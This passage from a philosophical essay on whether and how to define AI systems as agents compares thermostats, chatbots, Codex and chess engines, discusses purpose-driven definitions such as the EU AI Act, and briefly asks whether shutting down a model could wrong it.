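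Language models raise the same issue, though Kagan and colleagues don't say whether they are agents. As with the news about the nightly job, we can treat Codex's history as input to a fixed rule or as part of the rule. The first choice puts Codex in Class II, so it can't be an agent, and the second may put it in Class III. Abel and colleagues describe a very similar choice under adaptation. The choice has a reasonable basis, since the memristor's sensitivity changes much more slowly than its internal state, and engineers often treat slow variables as parameters. But it is still a choice, and we have to make it before we measure anything.

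### A kind of thing or a useful description

Another way to make agency objective is to find one property of agents that explains their other properties. Gold is a kind in this sense because its atomic structure explains its colour, weight and resistance to rust. Members of a functional kind share an ability, whatever they are made of. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions, that is, to represent what would happen if they did one thing or another. The definition covers natural and artificial agents.

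That property explains a good deal, since a system with it can plan, compare options and change course when its actions start to have different effects. But requiring it awkwardly excludes the program that learned to value a key through Q-learning, and probably bacteria too. Butlin considers the program a clear agent, but it stores only a score for each action and doesn't represent what the action leads to.

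| System | Information-processing class | Models what its actions would lead to? | Who answers for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | II, by the memory test | No | The householder or the manufacturer |
| Plain prompted model | II, if we count a call as one step | The job doesn't require it | Whoever relies on the translation |
| Chatbot with history | II or III, depending on what we call the rule | Perhaps, when it plans a lesson | The user and the provider |
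| Fixed workflow | II | No, the designer did that | The shop |
| Codex in an agent loop | II or III, as for the chatbot | Probably, when it works out what an edit will break | The programmer, her company and perhaps OpenAI |
| Chess engine | II | Yes, if it searches ahead | Whoever entered it in the tournament |

As in the earlier comparisons, a system in the table can have one of these features without the others. The chess engine may model outcomes very well but can't change its rule, and the thermostat starts itself but doesn't plan. Bacteria maintain themselves, which no software in the table does. Many of these features occur together in animals, so a single word usually works well for them, but engineers can build each feature separately.

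This favours the view that "agent" is a useful description, as Russell and Norvig treated it, over the view that it names a single kind. There might still be several closely related kinds, such as systems that model outcomes and systems that maintain themselves. A useful description can also be true or false. Keeling and Street mention the "glider" in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern that moves diagonally. Although no cell moves, a prediction of where the glider will be can be wrong.

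### Definitions for a purpose

If "agent" is a useful description, we should ask what it is useful for. Two philosophers recommended this at a symposium in May 2026, according to *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026). Dominic Martin said that debates about AI should begin with the question at stake, such as responsibility or governance. Jeff Sebo wanted to stop asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. He distinguished three kinds of agency, each of which matters to different moral questions. Minimal agency involves goals and adaptation, intentional agency adds beliefs and desires, and rational agency adds the ability to revise those beliefs and desires for reasons.

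The AI Agent Index, for instance, is meant to document products, so its natural candidate for the agent is the model with its harness, which is what a company releases. To be included, a system must have Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to a significant degree. That cut-off is vague, but it does little harm here, because a doubtful inclusion means some work for the compilers and an extra entry for readers.

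A law needs a firmer boundary. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to "AI systems" and doesn't define an agent. An AI system is roughly a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Those outputs include content as well as decisions, so the Act covers both the translator and Codex, whether or not Codex is an agent. It doesn't cover the thermostat, which follows a rule that a person wrote and infers nothing. Many of the duties depend on what the system is for, and they fall on the companies that supply or use it.

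Someone who knows the purpose of a definition can also criticise the definition. The global bank requires that agents change other systems. If it used that requirement to decide which systems might leak customer data, it would miss a read-only system that searches every account. An employee could point this out without a theory of agency.

Purpose helps less with questions about the system's own interests. To work out whether shutting Codex down could wrong it, we need to know whether there is anything there that can be wronged. Ending a conversation leaves the weights intact, while deleting the weights would stop every conversation that depends on them. A company might find it convenient to count only the weights, or only the conversation, as the agent, but that isn't evidence about which of them, if either, has interests.
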